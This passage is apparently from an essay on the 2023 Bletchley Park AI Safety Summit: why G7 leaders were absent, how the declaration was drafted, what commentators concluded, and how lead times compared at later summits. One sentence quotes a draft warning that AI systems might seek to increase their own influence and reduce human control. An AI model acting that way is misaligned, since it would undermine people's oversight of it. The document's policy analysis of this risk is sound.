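Officials said more when they appeared before the German parliament's digital committee on 15 November 2023. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), Benjamin Brake of the digital ministry said the G7 and G20, especially the G7, were surely the central forums for discussing AI regulation. Daniela Kluckert, a junior minister in the same department, said Germany had prompted the Hiroshima AI Process. Tobias Bacherle, a Green MP whose party was in the governing coalition, complained mildly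 about the number of forums and said Britain had now "opened another party".

So some people in Berlin did care more about the G7's work than about Britain's new summit, but the rest of the evidence suggests that this was not why Scholz stayed away. Anna Christmann, the economy ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, told the committee that the various forums complemented one another well for the time being, though governments would eventually have to bring them together. In its written answer, the German government called the summit an important milestone and a success.

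Germany also took trouble over its delegation. It sent four people on the first day and 12 on the second, when Habeck sat in Sunak's session. Christmann said he was there "representing the chancellor". On 21 October Bloomberg had named only Wissing as Germany's representative. Either Berlin decided in the last days before the summit to send someone more senior, or Bloomberg's sources knew only about the ministers' meeting. A government that wanted little to do with the summit would probably have sent only Wissing.

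German officials even used the visit to promote the G7's work. Wissing discussed the Hiroshima process with Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, and Brake said the many private meetings with other governments had been especially valuable for talking about the new code of conduct. The other G7 leaders' choices don't fit the overlap theory well either. Kishida and Meloni were the two who took part, even though Japan chaired the G7 that year and Italy was about to take over, so they had the most to lose if Britain's summit got in the way of the G7's work.

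Scholz was due to be in Nigeria and Ghana until Tuesday 31 October, the day before the summit, according to *The Global Week Ahead* (2023), a digest of upcoming events. It is unclear what he did on the next two days. Habeck flew to Britain on the day of Sunak's session, so Scholz would have needed no more than a day to attend. But after three days in West Africa and a trip to Israel earlier in the month, even one more day abroad was a lot to ask.

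An ordinary scheduling conflict is the best-supported reason for Scholz's absence, because it is the only one his government gave publicly, though vaguely. The G7 overlap may well have made the decision easier, because officials had little reason to clear his Thursday if they already thought the important talks were happening elsewhere.

### Macron

Macron had another engagement, a trip to Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan on 1 and 2 November. His office had announced the trip by 26 October, when the Uzbek news site Kun.uz published the dates in *Emmanuel Macron to visit Uzbekistan* (2023). On the day the summit opened, he was answering students' questions at a university in Astana, the Kazakh capital, according to the French government's transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République* (2023). The Uzbek presidency expected him in Uzbekistan the same day, according to its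 notice *French President to Pay an Official Visit to Uzbekistan* (2023).

Macron's office said the aim was to support both countries' independence and their ties with Europe. Trade was also a motive. Dozens of business leaders went with him, and the governments reached agreements on uranium mining and French investment in renewable energy, according to OSW's *Macron in Central Asia* (2023), an analysis from a Polish research institute. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, and a coup in Niger that July had put one of its sources of uranium in doubt. The trip gave Macron contracts, a foreign policy success of his own and a more prominent role than he would have had as a guest at Bletchley.

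Two official visits with economic forums and that many company heads take more than a few days to arrange, so preparations must have been well advanced on 21 October, when Bloomberg still listed Macron as undecided. His staff may have been keeping open the option of a short appearance at the summit, or Bloomberg's sources may not have known about the trip.

Knowing when Macron scheduled his Central Asian trip would help explain his absence. If he did so before Britain announced the summit's date on 24 August, he had a prior commitment, and an earlier announcement might have persuaded him to attend. If he scheduled the trip in September, after supposedly accepting Sunak's invitation, he preferred it to the summit. Neither government appears to have published the date of the invitation or of Macron's reply.

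France sent Bruno Le Maire, its economy and finance minister. He stood with Habeck, Harris and Meloni in the official photograph on the second day, according to an AFP report in The Jordan Times, *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023). France also agreed to host a later summit in the series, which suggests it saw some value in them. Macron therefore seems to have had other priorities on those two days, and there is no good evidence of hostility to Britain or its summit.

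### Trudeau, Kishida and Netanyahu

Trudeau almost certainly did not attend, although in December 2023 The Japan Times (2023) named him among the senior figures at the summit, together with Harris, von der Leyen and Meloni. *Prime Minister's itinerary for Thursday, November 2, 2023* (Canada's Prime Minister's Office, 2023) has him in the Ottawa area all day. He was to speak at the Sustainable Finance Forum at 9:00, which was 13:00 at Bletchley Park, then meet the Swiss president, Alain Berset, and answer questions in parliament in the afternoon.

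The itinerary shows only what the prime minister planned to do, but the Sustainable Finance Forum's summary report (2023) lists him among the participants. François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, represented Canada at the summit in Britain. His department announced two days beforehand that he would attend (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne to attend the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom*, 2023) and marked the end of his two-day visit on 3 November (Government of Canada, *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use*, 2023). Hemmadi's *Canada looks to make mark at U.K. AI Safety Summit* (2023) also lists Champagne among those attending and reports that Canada hoped to play a leading role.

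Trudeau's engagements on 2 November were fairly routine, apart from the meeting with Berset. He could probably have moved the speech and missed one session of questions if the summit had mattered enough to him. But he was due in Washington on 3 November for Biden's summit of leaders from the Americas, so going to Britain would have meant crossing the Atlantic twice in three days. A tight schedule and a modest interest in the event explain his absence well enough.

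Kishida attended online from Tokyo on 2 November, according to the Japanese Prime Minister's Office. He was leaving for the Philippines and Malaysia the next day and could not easily have gone to Britain first. His government was running the G7 talks, and he used Sunak's session to report on them. According to The Japan Times, he told the meeting about the G7 leaders' statement of 30 October and announced that Japan planned to complete a wider policy framework under the Hiroshima process by the end of the year.

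Singapore's prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, was also due to take part remotely, at Sunak's invitation, according to the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023). This makes a full diary a weaker excuse for the other leaders, since Macron, Scholz or Trudeau could perhaps have spoken briefly by video if Britain offered them the chance. But a leader who had already sent a senior minister had little reason to appear by video as well, and the organisers may have kept the remote option for guests in Asia.

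The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, is the clearest case of a leader whom the war with Hamas kept away. He had been due to attend, but on 21 October Bloomberg's sources said the war made this unlikely. Israel still took part.

### Late notice, the war and doubts about Britain

The war affected other guests less than might be expected. Bloomberg reported that it put von der Leyen's attendance in doubt, but she came. Biden, Scholz and Macron all flew to Israel in October, which must have disrupted their schedules, and the crisis gave any leader a good reason to skip an optional trip. But Scholz still went to West Africa in the last days of October, and Macron left for Central Asia straight afterwards.

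Some of those who did come also used the summit to discuss the war. Harris met António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, at Bletchley Park to discuss the humanitarian crisis in Gaza and how to get more aid in. A White House official said the meeting had been a "priority" for her as she prepared for the trip, according to press pool reports published by The American Presidency Project (2023). Sunak had told her the evening before that he expected to discuss Israel, Gaza and Ukraine with her as well as AI.

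Late notice is hard to separate from a diary clash, because leaders are always busy and an early date lets their staff plan other engagements around it. If the G7 governments had known the date in June, Macron's office could have proposed a different week to the Kazakhs, and Biden's officials could have considered it when they scheduled their own summit. Britain announced the date publicly only 69 days before the opening.

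The short timetable probably contributed to the absences of Macron, Scholz and Trudeau, though there is no record of any of them giving it as a reason. It matters less for Biden's absence, because Harris was the expected guest from early on. Meloni came despite the same timetable, so attendance also depended on whether a leader wanted to go.

Biden, Macron and Scholz may not have thought Britain worth the trip. Britain hoped to become an arbiter between the United States, China and the European Union after Brexit, according to the Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Britain aims for global leadership role with AI safety summit* (2023). It added that the EU had so far given priority to human rights and corporate transparency, while Sunak concentrated on extreme dangers. Gill doubted that Britain could lead for long when those three powers were so important to AI. He also questioned whether Sunak,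 near the end of his term, had the political stature to convene a global summit effectively.

These doubts are sensible, and foreign leaders' advisers surely shared some of them. A chancellor with one free day is more likely to spend it with a host who will still be in office in two years. But the absent leaders' governments sent senior people and praised the summit afterwards, though they might have done so out of politeness anyway. It is plausible that doubts about Britain had a small influence on Scholz, Macron and Trudeau, but nothing on record shows that they were the deciding reason for any leader's absence.

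### Was it a snub, and did rank matter?

Downing Street denied that there had been a snub, and it was probably right if a snub means a deliberate slight. No G7 government boycotted the summit, and the people they sent were more senior than some of the coverage suggested. The National expected "middle-ranking" cabinet ministers from France and Germany, but Le Maire was France's economy and finance minister and Habeck was Germany's vice-chancellor. Downing Street also pointed to Harris, von der Leyen and Guterres, according to The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?*.

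Despite the spokesman's confidence, the turnout was a disappointment. In August the government had promised that "country leaders" would take part. Sunak's session included nine foreign countries, but Meloni was the only visiting head of government in the AFP photograph. Sunak can't have planned for so few leaders when he announced in Washington that Britain would host the summit.

People disagreed about how much the absences mattered. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the summit was meant to make Sunak look like a world leader and to let Britain set the agenda, so "it does matter who turns up". He thought the decisions that shaped AI worldwide would come out of meetings with the United States and the EU, because Britain's market was too small to give it that influence on its own. On this view, Britain had to rely on persuasion, so it needed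 decision-makers to attend.

British officials thought speed mattered more than having every leader attend. Cleverly told AFP that there was no time to lose in coordinating a global response and that governments had to keep pace with the technology, adding, "we don't have a choice". Sunak's spokesman called hosting the first summit of its kind a "significant achievement". If new and much more powerful models were coming in 2024, it made little sense to delay the summit until all the G7 leaders were available.

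The officials had the better argument about the agreements, because Scholz and Macron could have changed little in the declaration by coming. The officials aimed to finish its wording by 25 October, a week before the summit, and Kluckert told the German committee that the participating countries had agreed on it in advance. She also said that the European Commission had collected the EU countries' positions and negotiated for them.

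Their deputies also seem to have been useful in the discussions. Daniela Brönstrup, the German official who prepared the summit for Habeck's ministry, told MPs that she had rarely seen such intensive debate on substance at that level. Habeck raised the risks and benefits of open-source AI, on which the scientists in the room disagreed sharply, and he pressed for the summary of Sunak's session to mention AI's opportunities at the start. Brönstrup had an interest in defending a meeting she had helped prepare, but her account is specific. Leaders with less time to study the subject might well have read out prepared statements instead.

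Menon was right about publicity and prestige, though. In the two weeks before the summit, journalists kept asking Downing Street who was coming, which took attention away from what the countries were about to agree. If more leaders had come, Sunak could also have claimed much more convincingly to have put Britain at the centre of AI safety. A later date might not have solved this, since there was an American presidential election in 2024 and a British one was likely that year too.

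The table gives the representation of the G7's seven members and the European Union.

| Member | The leader | Who represented it |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Justin Trudeau was in Ottawa | François-Philippe Champagne, innovation minister |
| France | Emmanuel Macron was in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan | Bruno Le Maire, economy and finance minister, in Sunak's session |
| Germany | Olaf Scholz did not attend | Volker Wissing, digital minister, on 1 November; Robert Habeck, vice-chancellor, in Sunak's session |
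| Italy | Giorgia Meloni attended | Meloni |
| Japan | Fumio Kishida joined online from Tokyo | Kishida, in Sunak's session |
| United Kingdom | Rishi Sunak was the host | Michelle Donelan, technology secretary, on 1 November; Sunak on 2 November |
| United States | Joe Biden was in the United States | Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary, on 1 November; Kamala Harris, vice-president, in Sunak's session |
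| European Union | Ursula von der Leyen attended | Von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, in Sunak's session |

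## November 2023 to 2026: what the short preparation cost

British officials sent other governments a draft of the Bletchley Declaration dated 16 October, about two weeks before the summit, and wanted to settle the wording by 25 October, Milligan and Deutsch reported in the Bloomberg story *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023). A person familiar with the matter told them that Britain was already close to a final version. The countries published the declaration on 1 November.

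This timetable was tight but manageable. From the start of formal talks on 4 September, officials had six weeks to produce the October draft, nine days for final changes and a week to spare before the summit. It is unclear whether they met their target of 25 October, but no account describes ministers arguing over the text at Bletchley Park.

Officials changed some of the wording after 16 October. The draft warned of harm from the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models, while the published declaration refers to their "most significant capabilities". The draft also said that AI systems might "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final text refers instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Both versions warn of catastrophic harm, but the edits made the declaration less alarming. They also suggest that governments still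 had time to object to the wording.

The organisers were not aiming for a more demanding text, though a longer negotiation might have produced one. Clifford told ChinaTalk they had said "from day one" that they expected the global part of the agreement to be thin. Getting both China and the United States to sign anything stronger would have been just as hard with a year to prepare.

### What was ready and what had to wait

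By the end of the summit the organisers also had the companies' agreement on testing, a plan for a scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and hosts for two more summits. But Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that much of the research the British government's AI taskforce presented at the roundtables had not been through peer review or "the full scientific rigour that we would want". This is the clearest admission by an official that something at the summit was unfinished, and a few more months would have helped.

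The taskforce was then becoming the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body for testing models. Mian told the committee that it was not yet "fully operational". Three leading AI companies had agreed during the summer to give the government access to their models, but the two sides were still negotiating the contracts a week after the summit. Clifford called the contracts "hugely complex", because they had to protect both commercial secrets and national security.

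Other matters were unfinished because people disagreed about them. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, welcomed the testing agreement but pointed out that governments would have to act if they found a model dangerous, and "the mechanism for acting has not been determined" (PoliticsHome's *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next*). Clifford listed open-source models, how broadly to define "safety" and the place of poorer countries as questions the summit left open. Governments have argued about some of these for years, so another six months of preparation would probably not have settled them.

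Longer preparation would not have made the scientific report ready for the summit, because governments first had to agree to commission it. Bengio's panel published an interim version in May 2024, before the next summit, and the first full report on 29 January 2025.

None of the organisers appears to have blamed a lack of time for anything the summit failed to do. Clifford told the committee that the results were "probably at the upper end of what we hoped for in the summer". He said that putting AI safety on the international agenda would probably have satisfied them then, and that it had been "important to do it quickly". He was assessing his own work, however, and organisers seldom criticise a date they chose themselves.

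Sunak has been a little more open about the risk. In 2026 he recalled on the podcast of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president (Tools and Weapons' *AI's Mythos Moment*), that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had visited him together in Downing Street, and that he had told his staff the next day that they needed to bring world leaders together. That visit was in May 2023, so he announced the summit on 7 June at most a few weeks after thinking of it, which helps explain why the government had so little to announce that day.

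Sunak wanted the summit held within six months, and some people inside the government doubted they could manage it. He compared their reaction to the television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, in which civil servants warn a minister off a bad idea by calling it brave. He also called summits in general "a little bit last-minute.com" and said nobody knows until they arrive whether the agreements will come together. He was more likely thinking of the companies' testing agreement than of the declaration, which was nearly complete in October.

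The interview was friendly, and Sunak now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, which signed that agreement. But he has little reason to invent doubts among his own officials, so that part of his account is probably reliable.

### The verdicts of November 2023

Most of the people who judged the summit in its first week were fairly positive. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government had called it a bold gamble beforehand. In Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* (2023), he gave several reasons for thinking it had worked:

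- Harris, von der Leyen and the heads of the main AI companies all came.
- Sunak seemed to have survived the row over inviting China.
- The television news was about driverless cars and cures for cancer more than about human obsolescence.
- The agreements were close to the best that anyone could plausibly have expected two weeks earlier.

Gill wrote that Britain had arranged the summit quickly and that key delegates were not confirmed "until very late in the day". But he treated this as a danger that Sunak had escaped, and did not identify any lasting damage. He was more worried about Britain's standing, because he thought other governments had "humoured as much as embraced" its wish to lead and might not do so again.

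Ciaran Martin, who attended the first day, praised the summit in an essay for the Blavatnik School of Government, calling it "a very good idea" and, overall, "very well executed". He argued that governments had failed to hold a similar conversation about the internet a generation earlier, and that this failure was still leading to cyberattacks. He considered Bletchley "more a conference than a summit" and conceded that the word "summit" may have been a mistake, because it makes Europeans think of exhausted leaders arguing over a binding text at four in the morning.

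Martin's main answer to the critics was that "the alternative was not a better summit". He argued that Britain had not competed with other countries to host the event, so without Britain there would have been no meeting at all. His praise of the organisation calls for some caution because he taught at the school where Jonathan Black held a fellowship, but he also called Sunak's decision to interview Musk in public "silly".

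The most enthusiastic assessment came from Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) wrote that the summit "beat the odds on several fronts". He thought the relationships people formed before and during it mattered about as much as the commitments. Many of the digital ministers there were among the first in their countries to hold such a post, and many delegates had never met before.

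That observation is useful, but Cuéllar's overall verdict deserves less weight because, as he disclosed, Carnegie staff had helped Britain with parts of the summit, including the ideas for testing models and for a scientific panel. He also overstated the result. He wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed the commitment to test models before release, but none of the four attended the session that produced it.

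Perrigo's *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* (2023), published in TIME, reported "limited, but meaningful, progress" and said there were few details on how governments would get early access to models. Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London who had feared that the organisers would shut out civil society, told PoliticsHome he was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of people who spoke. He still worried that technology companies would treat the agreement as "job done". The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted laws to back up the promises.

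The harshest description came from unnamed insiders who, according to The London Economic, called the event "the most extravagant job interview in history" because they suspected Sunak was hoping for a career in California after politics. They were criticising his conversation with Musk, not how officials prepared the meeting. The unions and campaigners who had called the summit a missed opportunity objected to its guest list and subject.

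Criticism of the speed itself is hard to find. One reader of *On the UK Summit*, a blog post on the forum LessWrong, commented that it was "regressive" to rush AI safety onto the international stage outside the United Nations. A single comment carries little weight, but the objection is reasonable, because the UN includes the many countries that Britain did not invite. Clifford took the opposite view, telling MPs that the next summit should not depend on the UN's new advisory body because such processes "traditionally take a long time".

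### Whether more notice brings more leaders

The disappointing turnout of national leaders is the problem people most often link to the short timetable. Later summits offer a rough test of that link, because their hosts had more time.

Sunak announced on 2 November 2023 that South Korea and France would hold the next two summits. The lead times for Seoul and Paris in the table run from that day. India's lead time runs from 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, where France named India as the next host. Geneva's runs from 25 June 2025, when the Swiss government said it intended to hold a summit there (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025).

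| Summit | Lead time | Format | Leaders who took part | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 147 days | In person, about 150 people | Sunak and Meloni; Kishida online | Biden, Macron, Scholz, Trudeau |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 201 days | Leaders online, ministers in Seoul | Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak as co-chairs; Kishida by video message | China had no part in the leaders' session |
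| Paris, February 2025 | 466 days | In person, more than 1,000 people | Macron, Modi, Scholz, Trudeau and others | Donald Trump, Keir Starmer |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 370 days | In person, delegations from over 100 countries | Modi, Macron, Brazil's Lula and many others | Trump, Starmer |
| Geneva, June 2027 | 726 days | In person | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The figures are not quite comparable. When Sunak named Korea and France as hosts, their summits had only a rough time of year, as Britain's did in June 2023. Switzerland's announcement was provisional, and its president confirmed it only in New Delhi in February 2026.

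The table seems to support the view that more notice brings more leaders. Paris and New Delhi had more than twice Bletchley's lead time and attracted many more presidents and prime ministers. Scholz and Trudeau, who both missed Bletchley, went to Paris. More than 20 heads of state or government reportedly came to New Delhi, or about one for every five countries represented. Bletchley drew one from 27 foreign countries, so the larger number of countries at New Delhi can't explain the whole difference.

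The organisers of the Seoul summit had 54 more days than Britain, yet no foreign leader travelled there for the leaders' session, because they had planned to hold it online. PoliticsHome was already calling it a "mini virtual summit" in November 2023. The session lasted an hour and 42 minutes, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Prime Minister Kishida’s Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session*, and Kishida contributed a video message. The ministry lists the countries that took part but doesn't say whether each one's leader spoke for it.

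So the Seoul summit is poor evidence on whether lead time matters. It does show that the hosts did not think leaders had to attend every meeting in person. The leaders' online session still produced a declaration, and ministers met in person the next day.

The attendance record of American presidents is a stronger reason to doubt that short notice was the main problem. Biden missed Bletchley, but Trump also missed Paris and New Delhi, even though France had 466 days to prepare. The United States sent its vice-president to both Bletchley and Paris.

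Sunak said on Tools and Weapons that when he visited Biden in Washington, the president told him the United States would support the summit "and would send the vice president". If that conversation took place during the June 2023 visit, Biden had decided to send Harris before Britain had set a date. Sunak was speaking nearly three years later and may have merged it with a later conversation, but his account fits the other signs that Harris was the expected guest from early on. Longer notice would almost certainly not have brought Biden to Bletchley Park.

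Macron, Scholz and Trudeau are the remaining leaders who might have come with more notice, but the four summits differed too much in host and subject to show whether they would have. Macron hosted the Paris summit, so his presence there doesn't show whether notice mattered. France also added jobs, investment and the environment to the agenda alongside safety, and leaders find it easier to attend a meeting where they can announce funding. The European Commission used the Paris summit to launch a €200 billion investment plan. Some leaders also had other business in New Delhi. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, the Swiss president held separate talks there with the Estonian president, the Finnish prime minister and Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy.

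AI had also become much more important to governments by 2025, so more leaders might have attended the Paris summit even if France had announced it only five months ahead. The effect of notice cannot be isolated, because no two summits had the same host, subject and year but different lead times.

The later summits show that a long lead time doesn't guarantee the guests a host most wants. Neither the American president nor the British prime minister attended in Paris or New Delhi. Based on this and the leaders' diaries in 2023, I tentatively estimate that one or two more G7 leaders might have come to Bletchley with more notice, with Trudeau and Scholz the most likely.

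### Whether more notice makes a better-run event

The New Delhi summit had about two and a half times as long to prepare as Bletchley and ran much less smoothly. Bloomberg reported that a security lockdown before a visit by Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, left delegates stranded without food or water. The organisers also closed the venue to the public on the day of the leaders' meeting, which angered people who had registered to attend.

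No account of Bletchley mentions a failure comparable to India's, and size is the most likely reason. India combined its summit with a trade exhibition of more than 300 exhibitors and kept it open for six days, while Britain had to move about 150 people around one site for two days. By keeping the meeting small, the British organisers probably avoided the worst effects of the hurry. A summit on the scale of Paris or New Delhi would have been close to impossible to prepare in 147 days.

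Geneva will be a better comparison for the preparation because the Swiss government is doing much of the same work earlier. It announced the exact dates, 21 and 22 June 2027, on 6 July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). That was 350 days before the opening, whereas Britain confirmed its dates 69 days before. By 12 August 2026, with 313 days left, the Swiss government had also chosen Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the work. Britain appointed Clifford and Black 83 days before its summit.

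The Swiss also plan to consult businesses, researchers and civil society in the months before the summit, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Britain's consultations came too late to change the programme, which was probably Bletchley's most avoidable weakness. The Swiss will avoid it if they consult early enough.

Geneva may be cheaper as well. The Swiss government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising it, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That is between £5 million and £6 million, or about a fifth of the £27.7 million DSIT spent. Some of the gap may be due to accounting, because the Swiss government originally expected sponsors and other outside contributors to help pay, and the figure may not include policing. Geneva will also use Palexpo, an existing exhibition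 centre. Because the two summits differ in both notice and venue, even the final bill won't show how much of any difference in cost came from haste and how much from building around a museum.

Longer preparation has made the summits less frequent. Milligan and Deutsch reported that Britain wanted follow-up meetings every six months. Clifford told MPs that getting the next one in six months instead of twelve was "a bit of a coup", since AI was moving too fast for a yearly report. Only the first follow-up kept roughly to that pace. The gaps between summit openings have been 202, 265 and 371 days, and the gap before Geneva will be 490. Swiss officials will have time to consult people properly, but governments will have gone 16 months without a summit while the technology kept changing.

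Some of Bletchley's organisers have since called for more structure. Sunak's AI adviser Henry de Zoete and Yoshua Bengio were among the 30 contributors to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a review published a week before the Paris summit. The review credited the series with a distinctive format, a regular schedule and real commitments from governments and companies. But it described the series as "an improvised sequence of summits" and argued that it now needed a more formal structure, including settled ways to choose hosts, guests and topics and to provide a secretariat.

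Britain had to invent most of these in the summer of 2023. The review does not blame it for improvising, since the first host had no existing secretariat to rely on. Hosts now have more notice. According to Swissinfo, the United Arab Emirates was already due to host in 2028 when Switzerland confirmed Geneva for 2027.

### The case for going quickly

Defenders of the short timetable argue that going first let Britain decide what the meeting was about. Mian told MPs that "we set a lot of the tram lines by hosting the first one", and Clifford said that Korea and France had agreed to host their summits on the understanding that these would be about AI safety.

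Britain's influence over the agenda did not last long. The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusion to the theme of safety, and France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. Sunak said on the Tools and Weapons podcast that Paris "felt like a slight change away from the agenda" of Bletchley, though he was "relatively relaxed" about each host choosing its own theme. In New Delhi he still defended the idea behind the series, arguing that AI was spreading so fast that leaders needed "a regular forum" (Digital Watch, *Keynote-Rishi Sunak*, 2026).

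Model testing has lasted better. Sunak said in the same speech that the leading companies were working with Britain's institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, to test models before release. This was the main practical promise of his own session in 2023. He has an obvious interest in saying that the work continues, but the institute still exists under a government of another party.

The close deadline also prompted others to act. Martin described the summit as a "forcing function" for the United States, which published its executive order on AI two days before the summit opened. Cuéllar made a similar argument and added that the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group founded by four AI companies, named its first director at about the same time. The White House had its own reasons for the order and would surely have issued it anyway, and the summit more plausibly affected its date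 than its contents.

Clifford's strongest argument concerned China. He told ChinaTalk in early 2024 that the Chinese AI industry had felt "very behind" in the autumn of 2023, when American restrictions on chip exports seemed to be working. That gave China more reason to talk. Within a few months Huawei's chips had improved and Chinese confidence was returning. Clifford said he didn't know whether Britain would have got even a thin agreement if the summit had been in May, though he added that this might be "too pessimistic".

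Later events support him only in part. China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024, as he would have predicted. But it signed the Paris declaration nine months later, so it had not lost interest in joint statements. The United States, under a new president, refused to sign in Paris. A host that waited until 2025 could easily have got China's signature but not America's.

When Jordan Schneider interviewed Clifford for ChinaTalk, he raised the main objection, that Bletchley was "an easy case" because it isn't hard to get countries to agree that a new technology is important. Schneider thought the difficult part would be agreeing on limits. Clifford accepted this as fair, but argued that a modest text, written while both powers were willing, would give them something to return to when relations were worse.

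Martin's point about the Olympic Games also weakens the argument for haste, although he did not intend it to. If no other country was competing to hold the first AI safety summit, Britain could have waited until the spring with little risk of another country holding one first. Britain had announced its summit in June 2023, and another country would have looked odd arranging an earlier one.

British politics set a firmer limit on how long the preparation could last. On 22 May 2024, the day after he co-chaired the leaders' session in Seoul, Sunak called a general election, which he lost in July. A summit planned for the autumn of 2024 would have had a different host, who might well have cancelled it. It would also have fallen in the last weeks of an American presidential campaign. Sunak could not have known the date of the British election in the summer of 2023, but he knew that 2024 was the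 likely year.

The deadline Clifford had stressed most, the arrival of much more powerful models in 2024, proved looser than he expected. Companies released better models that year, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Nobody could have relied on that delay in 2023, when the companies' own staff expected faster progress.

These arguments are convincing against a year's delay but much weaker against one of four months. A summit in early March 2024 would have had about nine months' notice. Officials could have consulted the public before writing the programme, the taskforce could have checked more of its research, and Macron, Scholz and Trudeau would have known the date before their diaries filled. The summit would still have come before the British election and before the models that Clifford expected that summer. The main risk would have been losing China's signature, and Clifford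 was still unsure in May how large that risk was.
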